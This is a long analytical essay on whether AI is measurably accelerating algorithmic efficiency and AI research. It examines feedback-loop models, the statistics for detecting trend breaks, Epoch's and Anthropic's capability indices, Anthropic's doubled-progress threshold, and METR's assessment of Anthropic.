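Efficiency can keep growing at the same rate even when AI makes a large share of the discoveries. In the simplest case, an AI system finds something that people or other software would have found at about the same time, as with AlphaEvolve's simplified TPU circuit. If AI made half of all discoveries this way and people made correspondingly fewer, efficiency would still grow 3x a year.

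More often, AI will probably find an improvement earlier than people would have. Suppose it eventually brings every discovery forward by six months. Efficiency is then 1.73 times as high as it would otherwise have been at any given date, but it still grows at the old rate of 3x a year. The trend is steeper only while the lead is building up. If that takes two years, the developer makes two and a half years of progress in that time, and efficiency grows about 3.9x a year. Growth then returns to 3x a year, even though AI still brings every discovery forward by six months.

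AI may also compensate for ideas becoming harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort. Inputs to AI research have grown too, at roughly the same rate as efficiency. The paper cites estimates that staff at frontier developers grew about 2x to 3x a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3x a year.

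If efficiency grows only as fast as research effort, slower growth in staff and chips should eventually slow the trend. Suppose staff and chips begin to increase research effort by only 2x a year instead of 3x. Without AI, efficiency growth would fall toward 2x a year. If AI systems multiply research effort by another 1.5 each year, it still triples and efficiency keeps growing 3x a year. AI would then account for 37% of the growth in research effort on a logarithmic scale, but a graph of efficiency would show the same straight line as before.

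AI labor is growing fast, though from a low base. According to the paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper weights each input by its share of research spending. If these models averaged 1% of spending, a 100-fold increase would add about 5% to research effort. By comparison, at 3x a year, research effort grows by 73% in six months.

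Researchers disagree about whether efficiency grows only as fast as research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which leaves out the chips used for experiments. If the number of chips has grown faster than the number of researchers, the comparison understates the growth in effort and makes research look more productive than it is.

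### The strength of the feedback loop

More efficient training produces more capable AI, which can help find further efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips:

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. R is research effort, which combines human work, AI work and chips for experiments. C is capability and A is algorithmic efficiency. The paper defines C as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, so one additional ECI point increases research effort by approximately 100 × ε(R,C) percent.

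| Term | What it measures | Value in the paper | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, the return to research | How much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1% | 1 | Efficiency and research effort both grow about 3x a year |
| ε(R,C), the response of research effort to capability | How much one ECI point adds to research effort | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |
| ε(C,A), the response of capability to efficiency | How many ECI points a given efficiency gain adds | 6.5 | A regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute |

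The last value is based on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as the equivalent increase in compute. Doubling either algorithmic efficiency or compute would then add about 4.5 points.

With these values, the product exceeds 1 if one ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%, since 1/6.5 is 0.154. At that level, a 1% efficiency gain adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1% and eventually produces another 1% efficiency gain. Each round of improvement is larger than the last if the response is stronger than this, and smaller if it is weaker.

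The paper's rough estimate of the actual response is a 9% productivity gain per ECI point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those points. The match is loose because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

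The 4x figure is probably too high, and it covers only the human part of research effort. If total research effort only doubled over those 16 points, the response was about 4.4% per point.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the response, though. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the response over those eight was 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham's team expects the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

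The threshold also depends on the efficiency trend. The paper does not vary this input, but the calculation is simple if research effort still grows 3x a year:

| Efficiency trend | Return to research | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3x a year | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6x a year | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10x a year | 2.10 | 7.3% |

At 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for the trend, the 9% estimate would pass the test.

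The figure of 6.5 may be too high, which would raise the threshold. A regression across models of different ages counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found this bias on its own capability scale. The slope was 0.22 across all models but averaged 0.168 within families of models that shared a training recipe. If the 6.5 is inflated in the same proportion, the threshold is about 20% instead of 15%.

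Whitfill and Cunningham, who wrote the feedback paper with seven others, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

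A loop that fails the test can still make the trend steeper. In the model, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of extra research effort from outside it by 1/(1 − loop strength). The paper's estimate implies a loop strength of about 0.56. If a developer hired enough people to add 1% to its research effort, efficiency would eventually rise by about 2.3% instead of 1%. AI could therefore be contributing a lot even though the paper finds that progress is probably not self-sustaining.

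### Telling two slopes apart

An analyst can look for an acceleration by plotting the logarithm of each model's efficiency against its release date, then fitting one line to the models released before a chosen date and another to those released after it. A steeper second line suggests an acceleration, but random scatter makes both slopes uncertain.

The standard error of a slope is the typical size of its random error. It equals the scatter of the models around the line, s, divided by the square root of the sum of squared differences between each release date and the average date. If n models a year come out at an even pace over a window of W years, there are nW models and the variance of their dates is W²/12. The sum is therefore about nW³/12, which gives

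standard error of one slope = s × √(12 / (n × W³))

The two slopes have independent errors of equal size, so their difference has a standard error √2 times as large:

standard error of the difference = s × √(24 / (n × W³))

Statisticians often treat a difference of two standard errors as clear evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

This illustration assumes ten models a year, a scatter of a factor of two and windows of two years, none of which are measured values. The scatter is ln(2), or 0.693, so the standard error of the difference is 0.38, and two standard errors are 0.76. Adding 0.76 to ln(3) gives 1.86, or a required rate of 6.4x a year. With windows of one year, the standard error rises to 1.07 and the required rate to about 26x. The required rate rises because shorter windows contain fewer models and leave less time for the two lines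 to diverge.

A rise from 3x to 6.4x a year is equivalent to 76 additional savings of 1% every year, or about one every five days. Even if the true rate were exactly 6.4x, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors, and so go undetected, about half the time. The rate would have to reach about 8.8x for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Better data would lower the required rate considerably:

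| Data | Rate needed with two-year windows | Rate needed with one-year windows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models a year, scatter of a factor of 5 | 17x | 440x |
| 10 models a year, scatter of a factor of 2 | 6.4x | 26x |
| 40 models a year, scatter of a factor of 2 | 4.4x | 8.8x |
| 10 models a year, scatter of a factor of 1.2 | 3.7x | 5.3x |
| 10 models a year, scatter of a factor of 1.05 | 3.2x | 3.5x |

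Cutting the scatter from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.2 helps detection more than quadrupling the number of models. Outsiders will struggle to do either, because they compare models with different designs and often have to guess how much compute each one used. A developer can train the same model with old and new methods and measure the difference directly. The company-level figures that Chan and colleagues propose for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance could therefore reveal changes that are invisible in public data.

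The same formula gives the time needed to detect a particular acceleration, again with ten models a year and a scatter of a factor of two:

| Rise in the yearly rate | Equivalent in extra 1% savings a year | Length of each window needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3x to 3.35x | 11 | 7.3 years |
| 3x to 4x | 29 | 3.8 years |
| 3x to 6x | 69 | 2.1 years |
| 3x to 9x | 109 | 1.6 years |

If AI increased the rate of efficiency improvement by a tenth, detecting the change would take more than 14 years of data, half from before it and half from after. By then the rate would probably have changed for other reasons.

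A one-off improvement does not change the slope, so the analyst has to look for a step between the two lines. With two-year windows and the same data, the standard error of the step is s × √(8 / (n × W)), or 0.44. The step would have to be a factor of about 2.4 to exceed two standard errors. A run at 50% utilization could at most double its training speed, which would be below that threshold even on a measure that included speed.

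These calculations are probably too optimistic. They assume that errors are independent, but compute estimates for several models from one developer may share an error. They also assume that the analyst knows when the acceleration began. An error in the conversion between capability and compute matters less if it stays constant over time. It scales the logarithmic growth rate in both windows by the same proportion, so the analyst could still detect the change even with both rates wrong.

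### A simulated acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues detected an acceleration much sooner in tests on artificial data. They simulated AI models whose capabilities improved at a steady rate until a certain date and twice as fast afterwards. They gave the models scores on artificial benchmarks, estimated capabilities from the scores, and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected the doubling within two to three months.

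The difference from the two-year calculation comes mostly from the inputs. The paper's example assumes 60 models a year and random noise of 0.05 capability units, or about one month of progress at the observed rate of 0.55 units a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a doubling equals 230 days of progress, about seven times the noise. With these inputs, the formula for two equal windows gives just under three months for a doubling to become clear, in line with the simulation.

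The two calculations also give similar results for the effect of noise. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take 4.1 times as long on average in the simulation, compared with 4 times as long according to the formula.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54%. One likely reason is that the method also chooses the date of the bend, and by trying many dates it can often find an apparent bend in random noise. If an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of an acceleration, and the method never misses a real one, a positive result raises that chance to only about 40% at the average false alarm rate. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

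The simulation also concerns capability rather than efficiency. Capability grows partly because developers use more training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate grows 4x to 5x a year. If compute grows 4.5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 13.5x. If capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their growth rate would require effective compute to grow 182x a year. With compute still growing 4.5x, efficiency would have to grow about 40x a year. If AI raised efficiency growth from 3x to 9x a year, capability scores would rise only 42% faster.

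Even that may be too much to expect if AI gets better mainly at optimizing AI systems. Cunningham's team distinguishes this narrow ability from the broad capabilities that matter for the economy. Efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities were held back, for example by a lack of suitable data. An index that combines many benchmarks might then show little change.

### From discovery to release

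An optimization cannot affect the public data until a developer releases a model that uses it. Eth and Davidson name training time as one of two major obstacles to a rapid acceleration, since each new generation could take months to train. They also note that more efficient algorithms could shorten training.

The delay before an improvement takes effect depends on the kind of improvement. A developer can install a faster kernel during a training run if the kernel leaves the results unchanged. A new architecture usually can't be used until the next run, and a better chip circuit can't be used until the chip is made.

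Suppose a new method needs three months of testing at larger scale, four months of training, and two months of post-training and checks before release. If researchers discovered it in August 2026, it would first appear in a model released in May 2027. An analyst who then needed two years of new models for clear evidence would not have it until May 2029.

A constant delay postpones the change in slope without making it smaller. If the delay varies between developers, the change spreads over a longer period and becomes harder to date. AI could also shorten the delay, which would look like faster progress for a while. If the delay fell from nine months to six over the course of a year, models released that year would incorporate 15 months of discoveries. Efficiency would appear to grow about 3.9x, even if researchers were making discoveries at the old rate.

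The delay matters especially for current data. If it is nine months, a model released in November 2026 would reflect only discoveries made by February, and nearly all of the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads came after that.

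## Capability indices examined for an acceleration

Most searches for an acceleration in 2026 have used a capability index, because it needs only benchmark scores, which outsiders can measure once a model is available. An efficiency series needs the training compute of every model in it, which developers of the newest closed models rarely disclose. In a discussion of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI noted that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

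Analyses of capability indices have found two accelerations. Scores across the industry began to rise faster in 2024, which is too early for AI-written code to be the cause. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. AI may well explain most of that second acceleration by now, but much of the evidence for this is secret.

### What a capability score leaves mixed together

More compute, better data, human ideas and help from AI can all raise a model's score. An analyst who finds an acceleration in the index must still work out which of these caused it, but companies keep most of the relevant figures private.

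The scale is another difficulty. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. Reporting an acceleration means comparing gains low on the scale with gains higher up. If the index's statistical model makes the later points slightly too easy to gain, steady progress will look like an acceleration.

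### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster. The series starts in December 2021, but Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023, which help determine the slower rate.

Other measures support the finding. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts, began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, showed strong evidence of an acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward.

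Epoch AI thinks reasoning models are probably responsible for the acceleration. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The fitted break comes five months before the first reasoning model, but a break in noisy data is hard to date, and reinforcement learning was becoming more important over the same period.

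AI-written code matches the timing of the acceleration much less well. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much. He doubts that the tools sped up anyone at an AI company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came out in September 2025. Anthropic's figures support his view, since Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code before February 2025.

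The faster rate could also be temporary. Companies initially used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute budget. Epoch's trend has not slowed so far.

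Reading the 90% as an acceleration in efficiency would be a mistake. If training compute grows about 4.5x a year and each unit of its natural logarithm adds 6.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, compute alone should add 9.8 points a year, more than the whole annual increase before April 2024. If each unit adds only about 5 points, after correcting for the bias that Ho and Denain's team found in such regressions, compute adds 7.5 points a year. Better methods would have to supply the rest, about half a point a year before April 2024 and 7.5 points a year after it, which correspond to efficiency growth of about 1.1x and 4.5x a year. No central estimate of the efficiency trend is nearly as low as 1.1x, so this conversion from points to efficiency fails for at least one of the two periods.

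### Anthropic's slopes around Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic used AECI to look for an acceleration. It fitted one line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen break and another to the scores of those after it.

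| Model at the break | Slope before, in points a year | Slope after, in points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3x |

The estimated acceleration more than doubles when the break moves by one model. The earlier slope hardly changes, because it comes from several years of models, but the later one comes from very few. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the steeper slope covers only 61 days. Over such a short window, a one-point error in either model's score changes the slope by 6 points a year.

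The result is unstable. Nine days later, in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend, Mythos Preview gained about 8.1 points in 61 days, a rate of 48 points a year, compared with 67 in the first card.

Slopes this steep also appear in series that nobody thinks are accelerating. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, the score rose by 6.0 points in the 96 days from o1-mini to o1, by 2.0 points in the next 104 days and by 2.4 points in the 16 days after that. These gains are equivalent to 23, 7 and 55 points a year, yet all four models belong to Epoch's steady trend of 14 points a year.

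Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above Anthropic's old line, within the margin of error. This does not show that progress had returned to normal, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. It also came out too soon after Mythos Preview for that model to have helped much with its development.

### Rival explanations for one high score

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd lists four possible causes of the jump: (1) it was a fluke or Anthropic was catching up, (2) Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute, (3) models learned general skills that help with many long tasks at once, or (4) AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd considers (1) and (2) the most plausible.

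The argument that Anthropic was catching up comes from a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about on trend. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that Naam used the same underlying scores as Anthropic, so the two charts do not contradict each other. Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, while Naam compared it with the best models from any company. If Anthropic had been behind, it could have improved unusually fast without speeding up the industry's frontier. The conversion is rough, and Todd heard that the converted score of about 161 was slightly too high.

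Extra compute could also explain the jump without any change in methods. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit of training compute, it would need only about 3.5 times the training compute of Opus 4.6 to gain 8.1 points. Anthropic has not published either model's compute. A jump of this kind would be hard to repeat every two months.

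Anthropic wrote in the card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. The company kept the details of the advance secret but gave outside reviewers more information.

In the same card, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported with Mythos Preview would speed up overall progress by less than 2x. It estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the observed gain, or about 40-fold. If the speedup in progress is a power of the productivity gain, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by 1.3x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, which Kwa used, the same gain speeds up progress by 2.1x. The estimated speedup depends at least as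 much on this exponent as on the productivity gain reported in the survey.

### A threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) summarizes its three conditions. The company must observe or expect two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity.

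Anthropic's estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. It estimated a speedup from all causes of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7x.

In the newest card, published for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. The filing is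 therefore not evidence that Anthropic has observed an AI-driven doubling. It also leaves out which future models the company has in mind and how much acceleration it expects from them.

Anthropic was already close to the threshold in the summer. Its public August risk report put the speedup from AI below 2x, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true value exceeded 2x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

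### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The best evidence for an AI-driven acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined unpublished benchmark scores, compute figures and records of algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 people at the company. It estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. More broadly, it judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised its staff.

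This estimate depends less on Mythos Preview than the April slopes did because METR included three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Those models also make its figure higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku card, but outsiders cannot test them. thezvi, who believes that progress is accelerating, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

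METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Similarly, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August report that something other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

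AI's share of the speedup is the hardest part to check. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. METR also had figures on headcount and on which staff had contributed to progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

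METR also warns that AECI concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, which could exaggerate the improvement. It adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make a normal rate look like an acceleration. However, if AI is automating more and more of the research, the current rate could already be higher than the average since October 2025. Ho and colleagues note that a method with a single break date handles such gradual accelerations poorly.

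A 1.9x acceleration would imply a very large increase in the efficiency trend. The table below again uses the assumptions that scores follow the logarithm of effective compute, that compute grows 4.5x a year, and that efficiency grew 3x a year before the acceleration.

| Speedup in capability scores | Efficiency growth needed if compute growth is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 1.3x | 6.6x a year |
| 1.5x | 11x a year |
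| 1.9x | 31x a year |
| 2.8x | about 325x a year |

If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 3x to 31x, it would be contributing about 186 additional 1% savings each year. Even the 1.3x that METR considers possible would require efficiency growth slightly above 6.4x, the level that would stand out in two years of public data.

A rate of 31x is higher than every central estimate of the trend, including those that count distillation. Anthropic's methods may be improving that fast, but it seems more likely that training on verifiable tasks now raises AECI scores by more than the conversion assumes. In that case, AI could be responsible for much of a real acceleration in scores, while efficiency measured in operations would have sped up much less.

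### Two readings of the same year

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September 2026 essay that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he asked the industry to slow down. The strongest support for this view is METR's assessment. METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, but after seeing the internal data, most of those on the project came to believe there was one. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the acceleration continued while Claude took on a rapidly growing share of the research. The main weakness is that this evidence covers only one company and relies mostly on that company's own index.

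Naam argued in the same month that the level of automation had risen while the rate of progress had not. Epoch's index supports him well. Its frontier has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while AI went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Developers' staff and compute also grew, so one might have expected some acceleration even without AI.

The steady trend in the capability indices is good evidence that coding assistants did little to advance the frontier in 2025. It can't yet rule out a large effect from the agents of mid-2026, because discoveries take months to reach released models.

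If Amodei is right about the industry, the acceleration must appear on an index that Anthropic does not control. At 1.9 times the old rate, the frontier would gain about 27 points a year and be 6 to 7 points above Epoch's line after six months. Epoch's 90% intervals for the early reasoning models are 3 to 5 points wide, so a gap that large should be visible, provided that it appears in several models and Anthropic's models lead the field. McCandlish has promised a report on the speed of progress at Anthropic. To support the claim that AI is the cause, the report would have to rule out growth in staff and experimental compute as the explanation.

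If Naam is right, the frontier will keep rising by about 14 points a year as models developed in the second half of 2026 come out, even if AI leads a growing share of research. He would also need to explain Anthropic's unreleased models. They might score lower on Epoch's benchmarks than on Anthropic's, or progress might return to the old rate with their successors, once the company has used up its gains from reinforcement learning.
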